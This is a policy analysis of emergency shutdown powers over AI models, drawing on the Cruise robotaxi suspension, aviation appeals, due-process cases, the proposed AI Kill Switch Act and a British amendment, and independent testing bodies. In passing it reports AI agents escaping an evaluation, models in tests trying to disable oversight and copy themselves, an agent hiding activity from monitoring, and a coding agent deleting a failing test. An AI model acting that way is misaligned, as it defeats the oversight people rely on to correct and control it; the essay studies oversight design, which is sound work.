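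On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless service and driverless testing, effective immediately. Cruise had heard through a political consultant the day before that a suspension might be coming. Its chief executive phoned the DMV's director that morning to plead for another solution, and a colleague tried to get one more day of talks. The order arrived by email at 10:28, just as the DMV announced it to the public.

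The DMV gave two reasons for stopping the commercial service. It found the vehicles "not safe for the public's operation", because the second movement suggested they might not respond safely when a pedestrian was involved. It also found that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by leaving that movement out of the briefing. The DMV suspended the testing permit in a companion *Order of Suspension* (2023), which relied on the same facts but applied different rules about unreasonable risk to the public. Cruise could still test its cars with a safety driver on board.

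The two orders came with different rights to a hearing. Cruise had five days to request a hearing on the commercial permit, and the DMV then had to hold it within 21 days. Cruise had 60 days to request one on the testing permit, but that order set no deadline for holding it. Requesting a hearing would not have paused either suspension. Under Section 228.22 of the California Code of Regulations, the DMV's director, or a DMV employee he chose, would have heard the commercial case.

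Cruise apparently never asked for a hearing. Instead, it halted its robotaxis across the United States, according to *Cruise Shuts Down Self-Driving Cars Due to California Safety Concerns*. That was probably sensible, because winning the argument about the video would have left the safety finding in place, and Cruise needed the DMV's goodwill to resume driving. The DMV had also sent Cruise questions to answer before reinstatement, such as what caused the dragging, how it had tested any fix, and why it had not shared complete data at first. Cruise therefore had a much clearer way to get its suspension lifted than Anthropic had with its order in June 2026. But the DMV alone would judge the answers, and it announced in its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) that there was "no set time for a suspension".

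### What the investigations found

Cruise commissioned two investigations and later filed both with the state's utilities commission (Cruise, 2024). The engineering firm Exponent examined the car's behaviour and reported on 12 December, seven weeks after the suspension. The car had tracked the woman accurately until the Nissan hit her, and then only intermittently. Just before the Cruise car reached her, its laser sensors could detect only her raised leg. The software therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it and recorded a side impact. The car was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but to pull over to the outermost lane after a side impact. It was already in that lane but failed to recognise this because of an error in its map. It came to a final stop only after detecting that one wheel was turning differently from the others.

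Exponent thought that the first impact might have been unavoidable and that a human driver would probably have hit the woman too. But an attentive human would have noticed the impact and checked before driving on, which supports the DMV's safety finding. The fault was in the software, so it affected other cars too, and on 2 November Cruise filed a recall covering 950 driving systems. That admission would have been available at a hearing held within 21 days, although Exponent's report was still weeks away. Exponent relied on data from Cruise, so its work was less independent than a government laboratory's would have been, but this matters less than usual because its main conclusion went against its client.

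The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the disclosure, reviewing more than 205,000 documents and interviewing 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors, but nobody from the agencies. More than a hundred employees had known about the dragging before the meetings. Those who met the DMV did not mention it because they had decided to let the video "speak for itself", and a bad internet connection may have frozen or blanked out the part that showed it. Quinn Emanuel did not find that anyone had set out to mislead the regulators, though it found some evidence that two senior employees were relieved when the DMV did not notice the dragging. City officials who saw the video without interruptions that afternoon noticed the second movement immediately and rewatched it several times.

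So the order was probably wrong in one detail. Officials described a video that stopped early, but it was more likely a full video that played badly. A hearing could have corrected that and tested whether keeping quiet counts as misrepresentation, but it would probably not have put the cars back on the road.

The timing of the order is harder to defend. The DMV acted 22 days after the crash and 11 days after it received the full video. It met Cruise on 13 and 16 October and asked about the second movement, so Cruise had a chance to explain itself, but did not know that its permits were at stake. The DMV could have used those 11 days to send a formal warning and ask for a written reply. But Cruise had not yet fixed the software, and any of its driverless cars could have repeated the mistake at any time.

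Later penalties concerned what Cruise had told its regulators. It offered the utilities commission $75,000 to settle and eventually paid $112,500. In September 2024 it agreed to pay $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator over incomplete crash reports, and in November it agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had filed a false report. The suspension and the loss of trust hurt Cruise far more than the penalties. The chief executive left, the company cut 24 percent of its staff, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before Cruise had returned to driverless service in California.

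### California's rules since April 2026

California finalised new rules in April 2026. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations* allows ordinary and immediate suspensions of commercial permits. An ordinary suspension requires 30 days' written notice. If the company asks for a hearing within ten days, the DMV must hold it before the suspension begins, and must postpone the suspension until it has reached a decision. The DMV can suspend a permit immediately for an imminent hazard, misrepresented safety information, or cars under an open federal recall, among other reasons. After an immediate suspension, the company still has five days to ask for a hearing and the DMV still has 21 days to hold it, with the order in force in the meantime. The DMV still provides the hearing officer.

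The California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations*, which covers testing, defines an imminent hazard as a substantial likelihood of severe injury if operations continue "before an investigation of the risk can be completed". This definition is useful because it ties urgency to the time an investigation would take. If officials could settle the question over a weekend and the danger is months away, they should investigate first. In commercial cases, however, the DMV can suspend a company at once without showing any danger if it alleges misrepresentation. Misleading information is also a ground for an ordinary suspension, so officials can often choose whether the company gets its hearing before or after it is suspended.

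The test for many ordinary suspensions is whether there is an "unreasonable risk" of death or injury. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) points out that the rules don't define "unreasonable risk".

The new rules also give the DMV milder options. It can shrink a company's fleet, confine the cars to certain areas or hours, or require a person on board, and it can impose these limits immediately if the hazard is imminent. Before the October crash, the DMV had asked Cruise to halve its fleet after an incident between one of the company's robotaxis and a fire engine, according to InsideEVs.

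### An outside check within five days

California's DMV reviews its own emergency orders, but in aviation a separate agency does the review. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues certificates to pilots, airlines and others, and can suspend or revoke them. Under section 44709 of the U.S. Code, it must first tell the holder its reasons and, except in an emergency, let the holder answer. The holder can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which also investigates crashes. An appeal normally puts the order on hold, but if the FAA declares an emergency, the order takes effect immediately.

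Before April 2000 the holder could not ask the board to review that declaration. Pilots' unions, airlines and other groups supported a change that would give "due process to certificate holders where now none exists", as AVweb's *The "Hoover Dam"* recounts. Congress added a fast check, which the NTSB's *Practice and procedures* describes, so the full sequence is now as follows:

1. The holder has 48 hours from receiving the order to ask the board to review the claim of an emergency.
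2. The board must answer within five days of that request. If it finds no emergency, the order goes on hold while the appeal continues.
3. The board must decide the appeal itself, meaning whether the suspension or revocation was justified, within 60 days of its filing.
4. Anyone with a substantial interest in the result then has 60 days to petition a federal appeals court.

A single administrative judge makes the five-day decision, and nobody can appeal it to the full board. The NTSB kept this arrangement because a second layer of review would hardly fit into five days. Under the board's rules, as reproduced by FindLaw, it cannot extend the 48-hour filing deadline, so a pilot who receives an order on Friday evening must file by Sunday evening.

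The procedure separates the question of whether the order is right from the question of whether it must take effect before it is reviewed. A judge can answer the second quickly without settling the first. If the same rule had covered Commerce's June letter, Anthropic would have had until the evening of Sunday 14 June to object and would have received an answer by Friday 19 June. A successful objection could have brought both models back eleven days before Lutnick withdrew the letter.

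It might not have succeeded, though. In the five-day review, the judge largely assumes that the FAA's factual allegations are true and asks whether delaying the order would endanger safety, although both sides may submit evidence on that point. This works well enough when the FAA alleges that a pilot flew drunk, because the danger is obvious if the allegation is true. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the flaw was, so a judge who started from the government's account would have assumed the point in dispute. An AI version of this procedure would need someone to test the model within those five days.

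Figures on how often the judges reject an emergency finding are hard to come by, so it is difficult to know whether the review restrains the FAA or mostly confirms what it has already done. A low rejection rate would not prove that the review has little effect, since officials who expect a review may make fewer weak claims.

Under *49 USC 20104*, the U.S. transportation secretary can restrict a railway immediately in an emergency, and the order must explain how to obtain relief from it. If someone petitions for review and the government does not finish the review within 30 days, the order lapses unless the secretary finds in writing that the emergency continues. A slow review can therefore end the government's order, whereas under California's emergency rule delay hurts the company.

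### When the Constitution allows the hearing to come later

For more than a century, the Supreme Court has accepted government action before a hearing. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), city inspectors wanted to seize and destroy 47 barrels of poultry that they considered rotten. The company argued that poultry in cold storage could not hurt anyone while a court considered the matter. The Court held that the city could still destroy the food at once, because the owner could sue for damages afterwards. In that lawsuit, the officials would have to convince a jury that the food had been unfit to eat.

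So the inspectors had a strong reason to be right. A company that sues under the Administrative Procedure Act cannot seek damages from officials, so a later hearing protects it less than it protected the owner of the poultry.

In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the federal agency that insures bank deposits had suspended a bank president from his job after a grand jury indicted him for crimes of dishonesty. The agency did not have to hear him first, but by statute it had to hold a hearing within 30 days of his request and decide within another 60. The Court unanimously upheld the procedure, reasoning that the government may postpone a hearing in limited cases where it has an important interest, needs to act promptly and can offer "substantial assurance that the deprivation is not baseless or unwarranted". The indictment provided that assurance because the grand jury, which was independent of the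 agency, had already found probable cause.

The justices also considered when a later hearing comes too late. To judge the delay, they weighed much the same factors as in *Mathews*, and they found 90 days acceptable in Mallen's case.

On this reasoning, the evidence available on the first day matters as much as the speed of the hearing. The DMV had a video of the car dragging someone, and nobody disputed that it was genuine. Commerce had Amazon's finding about Claude, which Anthropic disputed. An independent technical assessment could fill the grand jury's role in an AI case if the tester finished before the order or very soon after. The constitutional minimum is also rather weak, since a developer could lose most of its customers in 90 days. Legislators who want review within a week therefore have to write that deadline into the statute, as Congress did for aviation.

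### Calculating the cost of waiting

A simple calculation shows when acting first makes sense. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *H* the harm per day if it is, *C* the cost per day of a restriction that turns out to be wrongful, and *t* the number of days a hearing takes. If the hearing comes first, a real danger continues for *t* days, so the expected cost is *pHt*. If the official acts first, a harmless product stays off the market for *t* days, at an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*Ct*. Acting first is cheaper when

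*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dangerous model would do $50 million of harm a day and a wrongful shutdown would cost $5 million a day. A shutdown is then justified if the probability that the model is dangerous is above 5/55, or about 9 percent. If the harm is $10 million a day, that threshold rises to 5/15, or about 33 percent. An official who fears a very large harm can therefore be right to act on evidence too weak to win a case in almost any court.

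The length of the hearing drops out of the threshold, so a faster hearing doesn't change which option is better. It does change how much either option costs. With a 20 percent chance of real danger, and harm of $50 million a day, the expected costs are:

| | Hearing takes 5 days | Hearing takes 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing first | $50 million | $600 million |
| Acting first | $20 million | $240 million |

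In this example, acting before a five-day hearing rather than after it saves $30 million. If the official already acts first, cutting the hearing from 60 days to five saves $220 million. The length of the hearing may well matter more than whether it comes before or after the action, though arguments about emergency powers tend to focus on the order.

The formula leaves out the cost of a justified shutdown, when users still lose a useful tool for those days. If the $5 million a day is lost either way, the threshold becomes *C*/*H*, which is 10 percent in the first example and 50 percent in the second. The correction barely changes the threshold for a catastrophic danger but changes it a lot for a moderate one.

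Some harms, such as deaths, are also permanent, and a developer cannot recall a model's weights once strangers have copied them. Such harms strengthen the case for acting first. But a wrongful order can do permanent damage too, if customers sign long contracts elsewhere or investors give up, and a start-up with one product might not survive a 60-day wait. Multiplying a daily loss by the number of days understates both kinds of harm.

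A partial restriction is a third option. Suppose that requiring a human supervisor removes 80 percent of the harm and costs $1 million a day if it turns out to be unnecessary. If the chance of danger is 20 percent and the harm would be $50 million a day, the expected cost of requiring a supervisor is $2.8 million a day, compared with $4 million for a full shutdown and $10 million for doing nothing. A full shutdown becomes the cheapest option only when the chance of danger is above about 29 percent. The DMV chose a partial restriction when it let Cruise keep testing with safety drivers. With an AI model, officials might switch off one capability or limit access to vetted users, if the developer can enforce the limit, which Anthropic could not do in June.

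The calculation also assumes an official who wants to minimise total harm. Estimating *p* does not reveal whether the official's stated reason is a pretext, like the one Lin saw in the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic. If an order is retaliatory, *C* also leaves out the harm done when other companies decide to keep quiet.

Even an honest official has a reason to overstate *p*. If a system they left running kills someone, an inquiry will probably name them, while a mistaken suspension mostly hurts a company. A threshold of 9 percent is also so low that they would barely need to exaggerate to justify an order. If every emergency order were issued at exactly that threshold, about ten in eleven would turn out to be unnecessary, even if officials estimated the risk perfectly. A long run of mistaken orders would therefore not prove that anyone had abused the power, which makes real abuse harder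 to spot. An outside body could help by estimating *p* before the official acts, as the grand jury in effect did in *Mallen*. Paying compensation for wrongful orders would also help, though officials might then hesitate when the danger is real.

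## Emergency shutdown powers with a built-in appeal: the AI Kill Switch Act and a British proposal

Congress has not given any official a power over AI models like the California DMV's power over driverless cars. In 2026, legislators in the United States and Britain proposed such a power, and both proposals included a process for reviewing orders. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on 23 July. In Britain, Labour MP Alex Sobel tried to add a shutdown power to a cybersecurity bill. Neither proposal had become law by the end of November.

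### What the American bill covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give emergency shutdown powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency. It covers AI systems trained with computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company must also offer the technology to others, for example through a hosted service, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A new company's first model would therefore not be covered until the January after its release at the earliest. The Secretary would have to update these definitions by rule every year, so the department could expand its own powers without new legislation.

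An order requires a "covered incident", which must happen outside structured testing. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- the system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
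- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the unintended-conduct trigger requires harm. Read literally, the definition of loss of control covers a coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug.

The triggers are narrow in one respect. The Secretary must determine that an incident "has occurred", so a dangerous flaw that nobody has yet exploited would not be enough for an order. Brad Carson, whose group Americans for Responsible Innovation supports the bill, described it more broadly, as letting the government act when a deployed system poses "a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The phrase "credible risk" appears in the bill, but in a passage about the tools developers might have to build.

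The sponsors' announcement, the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), presents the bill as a response to two events of that summer, the Hugging Face break-in and the Commerce Department's "awkward" use of export law against Claude. The bill probably would not have covered either. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal evaluation, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents in testing. Homeland Security could argue that the test ended when the agents reached the open internet, since the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a "controlled environment". But the bill also excludes "other structured testing", which it does not define. In the Claude case, Amazon's researchers had found a way around the safeguards, but no publicly known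 incident had followed, so Homeland Security would probably have had no power to act.

### What an order could require

Before issuing an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but does not need their agreement. The order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. It may require the developer to stop the model from answering requests, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, or shut the system down.

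Developers would have to maintain the ability to do all of these things. When the department writes the rules, it must also consider a graded set of tools, from throttling the model's speed or computing power, to disabling one capability, to suspension and shutdown. It must also consider switching customers to a backup or an earlier version. The department only has to consider these tools, so it could require just an off switch. That would be unfortunate, because an official can order a partial restriction only if the developer has built the means to carry it out, which Anthropic had not done in June.

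A developer that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the logs of what the system did. It must also notify operators and users as far as practicable and confirm that it has complied. The department must then verify compliance by audit, inspection or similar means. The preserved logs help the department, and a developer will also need them if it wants to prove the department wrong.

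Penalties reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The department must give notice and a chance for a hearing before it fines anyone, but it can order a shutdown without either. A company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from a model takes in more than $20 million a day, so it might lose less by paying the higher fine than by obeying. The Attorney General could still ask a court to compel the company to comply.

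The bill also excuses a violation that results from a "technical defect" if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery. If the off switch failed during an emergency, the developer could argue that it had 30 days to repair the switch.

### The appeal, the court and the report to Congress

The developer has 48 hours from the order to petition the Secretary for reconsideration, and the petition does not pause the order. The Secretary, again acting through the director of CISA, has five days to decide. If the Secretary does not decide by then, the petition counts as denied.

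Under the bill, the developer has 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that ruled on the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, to review the order. It apparently need not petition the Secretary first. If it does, it will probably have to wait for the Secretary's answer before going to court, because the D.C. Circuit generally treats an order as not final for a company that has asked the agency to reconsider it. The deemed refusal limits that wait to five days.

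The bill sets no standard of review, so the court would presumably apply the Administrative Procedure Act's arbitrary-and-capricious test. This would be an improvement on the June letter, because the export statute exempts the Commerce Department from that test and the bill does not. Under *Loper Bright*, the judges would decide for themselves what counts as a "loss-of-control scenario", but they would probably defer to the department on what the model had done. A developer could also argue that an order was not "proportionate" if the department had shut down a whole model when suspending one account would have been enough.

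The bill also does not mention a stay from the court. It says only that a petition to the Secretary does not pause the order, which presumably leaves judges their ordinary power to pause it. The bill gives only the developer a right of review. A customer in Legion LegalTech's position would have to sue in a trial court, and the government would argue that Congress meant to exclude customers.

The bill's most serious omission is an expiry date. An order would last until the Secretary lifted it, and the bill sets no conditions for lifting one. A developer that repaired the fault on the tenth day would be past the 48-hour deadline to petition, and the bill gives it no later opportunity to show that the danger has passed. This would probably be common, since Anthropic and the Commerce Department needed 18 days in June to agree on a fix. The developer could still ask informally, but the department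 would have no duty to reply.

The Secretary must also report to Congress on the incident, including the determination behind the order, the actions ordered and the company concerned. The bill sets no deadline for this report, so members of Congress might learn of a shutdown from users before they hear from the department. It also does not specify which committees should receive the report. The Secretary would not have to explain why a milder measure would have failed, as the Secretary of War must under § 3252.

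### An imagined incident

Suppose a developer's model runs software agents for thousands of firms, including one that routes ambulances. At 8 a.m. on a Monday, an agent at a freight company stops sending its activity log to the developer's monitoring system but keeps working.

| Hours since the log stopped | What happens | Position under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | The developer notices the gap | It has 15 days to report a covered incident |
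| 10 | The freight company calls CISA itself | The bill sets no minimum standard of evidence |
| 20 | After calls to Commerce and the intelligence director, the Secretary orders a full shutdown | The developer has no right to prior notice or a hearing |
| 22 | The model goes offline and ambulance dispatchers return to manual routing | The developer must preserve the weights and logs and notify users |
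| 32 | The developer learns that a technician at the freight company had switched off the log, and petitions | It had until hour 68, and the order stays in force |
| 152 | The Secretary has not replied | The silence counts as a refusal |
| 153 | The developer asks the D.C. Circuit for a stay | The bill has no rule on stays |
| About 825 | The court rules, if it takes the four weeks it took over Anthropic's request | The model has been offline for 33 days |

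A conscientious Secretary would lift this order at hour 33, because the mistake is simple and the developer can prove it. But the bill does not require anyone to read the petition. Congress could reverse the default, as it did for railways, so that the order lapses unless the Secretary finds in writing that the emergency continues. A busy official can make that finding within five days, even in a real crisis.

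If the agent really had switched off its own log, the delay would come earlier, because the developer could lawfully wait 15 days before telling the department. Without the freight company's call, the agent might have kept working during that time. That deadline is much too long for an emergency power. A developer that takes the incident seriously would presumably stop the agent itself, so the government would not need an order.

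### Reconsideration by the official who issued the order

Asking the same official to reconsider works best when the official has made a factual mistake, as in the freight case. It is quick, the official already knows the file, and nobody has to win a legal argument. It can also turn into a negotiation in which the developer offers to disable one capability if the department allows the rest.

Asking the agency that issued an order to reconsider it works badly when the two sides disagree about how dangerous the system is, or when the official has publicly committed to the order. Anthropic asked the Pentagon to reconsider its exclusion under § 4713, and the department left it in place. Under the Kill Switch Act, the director of CISA would be involved in both the order and the reply, and would know that reversing a shutdown after three days looks like an admission of error.

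A separate board, like the one in aviation, would have no earlier decision to defend. But a board for AI shutdowns might hear only one case every few years, and it would need members with technical knowledge and security clearances who could start work at short notice. They might also be nearly as cautious as the Secretary, because they too would be blamed if they let a dangerous model back online. Congress could combine the two kinds of review by letting the Secretary correct obvious mistakes in the first two days and sending any remaining disputes to a board.

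### Objections and the supporters' answers

Anyone who steals the credentials for a shutdown mechanism, bribes an employee or forges an order could take a widely used model offline. British MPs raised a similar danger in a June debate, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The chair of Parliament's national security strategy committee recalled that Norway and Denmark had discovered kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China. The American bill has no rule on how a developer should check that an order is genuine, although the department could add one.

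Supporters think developers need the mechanism anyway. In the announcement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Mark Beall, head of the AI Policy Network, compared it to the brakes that let a car go fast. He expects companies with reliable controls to win customers in riskier markets. Large developers can already switch off their hosted models, as Anthropic did in one evening in June, so the bill would add less exposure than it seems to. For the same reason, the requirement to keep an off switch would change less than the power to order its use.

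A shutdown could also disrupt hospitals, utilities or banks that may come to depend on a model. The sponsors say the graded framework addresses this by matching the government's tools to the severity of the incident. The department would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules, but the bill does not repeat that duty for individual orders. A Secretary acting at night might not know that the ambulance service uses the model, and the proportionality requirement helps only if someone tells the Secretary in time.

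Officials may also misread the trigger. A gap in a log could be deliberate concealment, a software bug or a technician's mistake, and "intention" is hard to establish in a machine. The argument for acting on such signs anyway is that they may be the only warning. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, said in support of the bill that advanced models in controlled tests had tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves elsewhere. An official who waited for deaths or costly damage might no longer be able to stop such a system. This is a good reason to let concealment trigger an investigation or a brief suspension, but a weaker reason for a shutdown with no end date.

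The announcement also cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. Supporting that requirement is not quite the same as supporting a government power to use the capability.

In late November the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends, and told Bloomberg Government that "it can be done in a lame duck session". Otherwise, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January. By then Lieu will be the fourth-ranking Democrat in a House his party controls, so the bill would have better prospects than it had in July.

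### The British amendment

Sobel told the House of Commons on 2 June that there was "no big red button" to shut down a dangerous data centre, and that most of the public would be surprised to learn this (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*, 2026). His amendment, New Clause 12, had eleven co-sponsors from Labour, the Conservatives, Plaid Cymru and the independents.

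Sobel (2026), in *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, proposed letting ministers make regulations that would allow the Secretary of State to direct the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system it deploys. The Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe that someone or something had compromised an important network, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the compromise posed a catastrophic risk. Such a risk includes large-scale disruption of essential services and severe, large-scale harm to human life. The Secretary of State could act before anyone was hurt, but only if the possible harm was very large. The American bill, by contrast, requires an incident but often doesn't require any harm.

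The campaign group ControlAI supported both proposals. According to Computer Weekly, its founder, Andrea Miotti, said on X that the amendment would also help if someone were developing superintelligent AI in Britain. That is doubtful, because the amendment covers AI systems that many people or essential services can already use, and it requires an existing compromise of a network. A secret training run would probably fall outside it.

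The amendment expressly provides a right to go to the High Court only when ministers use a separate set of enforcement powers, not when they issue a shutdown direction, although accounts of it mentioned a right to challenge a shutdown. Those powers apply where an operator is suspected of breaking the rules on preparing for a shutdown. Ministers using them would have had to give the operator written reasons and tell it of its right to go to the court, which could then confirm, vary or cancel the requirements and order compensation. An operator that obeyed a shutdown direction could still seek ordinary judicial review, but British courts seldom award damages in such cases. On this reading, a suspected offender would have a better remedy than a company that complied, an odd result that may be due to careless drafting.

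In other respects, Sobel's text is better than the American one. Within seven days of a direction, the minister would have to give Parliament a report with reasons and try to arrange a debate in each House. Data centres would need secure channels for receiving directions and would have to rehearse a shutdown. The regulations would also have to set out what an operator must do before resuming, including reporting the incident and preventing a recurrence. But closing a whole data centre also stops unrelated customers' work. In the June debate, Sobel quoted the government's statement that data centres "underpin almost all economic activity and innovation".

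MPs debated Sobel's amendment on 16 June along with many others. They voted on three amendments that day, but not on his, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The bill then went to the House of Lords without his clause. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar power there and called it a "vital safety net".

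The British government rejected the proposal on 11 September. The Cabinet Office said Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" because blocking a model at home would not stop people from developing or misusing it elsewhere. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) quotes the BBC's judgment that the government's opposition made the proposal unlikely to become law.

The Cabinet Office's argument is strong when a model runs abroad but weaker when an attack runs on computers in Britain, one of the two threats Sobel had described. Cutting power to those computers would at least stop that copy of the model and force an attacker to find other machines.

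British dependence on foreign models strengthens the government's point. During the Commons debate, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science and technology committee, cited Washington's withdrawal of Fable 5 from foreigners four days earlier. A British hospital that uses an American model may be more likely to lose it suddenly because of an order from Washington than one from London, and the hospital would have no say in either order.

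In October the government proposed its own amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objected that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

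## Who checks the technical facts: government testers, licensed evaluators and the American bills of 2026

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the official who orders a shutdown would also determine what the AI system had done. Both disputes over Anthropic had the same weakness. At the Pentagon, Emil Michael assessed the risk of using Anthropic as a supplier while negotiating its contract. At Commerce, Howard Lutnick signed an order about a safety flaw, and the federal office that tests for such flaws was part of his department.

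Officials in that position have reasons to treat weak evidence as strong. In an independent technical assessment, a tester answers the factual questions, such as whether a bypass works, how often, and what it lets the model do. The official then decides whether the answers justify a restriction, which means weighing harms that no test can measure. If the official goes against the findings, a court can ask for the reasons.

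### What makes a tester independent

The power to dismiss the tester's director probably matters most, because a director who could lose the job over an unwelcome finding has a reason to soften it. Financial pressure usually takes longer to have an effect. A department can underfund a testing office it dislikes, and a tester that depends on fees from developers may not want to lose a customer.

A tester with an ordinary account can confirm that a bypass of a model's safeguards works. The tester needs access to the model without its safeguards, the developer's logs, and enough computing power to try thousands of variations to find out what else the bypass makes possible. A developer that grants this access voluntarily can withdraw it.

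Findings are harder to alter or ignore once the tester has published them. If the method is dangerous, the tester can usually publish the result and keep the method secret.

Conflict-of-interest rules are difficult because most people able to evaluate frontier models have worked for one of the few companies that build them. Some still hold shares or hope to go back. A strict ban on such ties would leave almost nobody to hire, so it is more realistic to require evaluators to disclose them and to wait before joining a company they have tested.

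### CAISI in late 2026

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. By October the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, though many people still use the old name.

It is very small, with roughly 30 staff and about $30 million in total funding since 2024, according to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. It has nevertheless carried out more than 40 evaluations and has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. It tested Fable 5's safeguards in June, but the public knows the result only from Anthropic's summary.

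All of this testing is voluntary. The executive order of 2 June set up voluntary reviews before release and told agencies to develop classified benchmarks. Rasser notes that the order explicitly disclaimed any mandatory licensing or preclearance. CAISI therefore cannot require a developer to hand over a model, and a bad result does not by itself prevent a model's release.

CAISI's independence has weakened during 2026. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the*, 2026, an Associated Press story). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). Since then the head of CAISI's parent institute has also been its acting director. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform,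 and in August members of Congress began asking why.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a similar account from The Information, a technology news site. The Information reported that about six months earlier Lutnick had invited two White House officials, science policy head Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to co-manage the centre. It also reported that three of the centre's senior staff were now due to move to the White House and report to the two men.

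Some people see an advantage in placing the testing office close to the President, because it may get more attention and money there. That could improve its testing, but it would not make the testing a better check on the President's officials, because they would be supervising the people meant to check their facts.

In June the House Science Committee approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A future Commerce Secretary could then no longer abolish it by memo. But under the text published by the House Science Committee (2026), the Secretary, acting through an under secretary, would still appoint the director, who must have relevant experience.

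Meanwhile the White House has turned to private auditors. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. These auditors could at least know a model well before a dispute begins, but the arrangement is voluntary. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies had already objected in a September letter to Senate leaders that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (ARI, 2026). They asked Congress to make independent audits mandatory and have the government set the standards.

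### Britain's institute

Britain's AI Security Institute has far more money than CAISI but no greater legal power over developers. The Associated Press puts CAISI's $10 million a year at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, while Rasser puts it at about one-tenth. Rasser also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that a properly equipped CAISI would cost about $84 million a year, roughly what Britain spends on its institute.

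The British institute tests models by agreement with their developers and cannot block a release. Its budget lets it study many models in depth and publish what it finds, but the June shutdown showed how easily it can lose access. The inspection power that British ministers proposed in October would give the government a legal right to test, but it is less clear how ministers would enforce it against a company whose staff and servers are in California.

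### The FRONTIER Act and its licensed evaluators

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with other members of both parties. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925. The bill would create a market in private evaluators, called independent verification organisations, which the government would license and supervise.

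Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), an applicant for an evaluator's licence must submit a plan describing its tests, its staff and subcontractors, how it will keep its methods up to date, and how it will prescribe corrections when it finds a fault. It must also show that it is independent of the AI industry and disclose its funding sources. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, grants the licence and must revoke it if the evaluator's independence is compromised or its methods become obsolete.

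The evaluator also loses its licence if a model it verified turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it can show that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This rule discourages evaluators from being lenient to win a developer's goodwill, but they may respond by flagging every conceivable weakness to protect themselves.

These evaluators assess only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in such spending must hire a third party every year to audit whether it follows its own published safety framework. The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, but neither may have a financial interest in the other. Before 2008, bond issuers similarly chose and paid their rating agencies,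 which gave top grades to mortgage securities that later failed.

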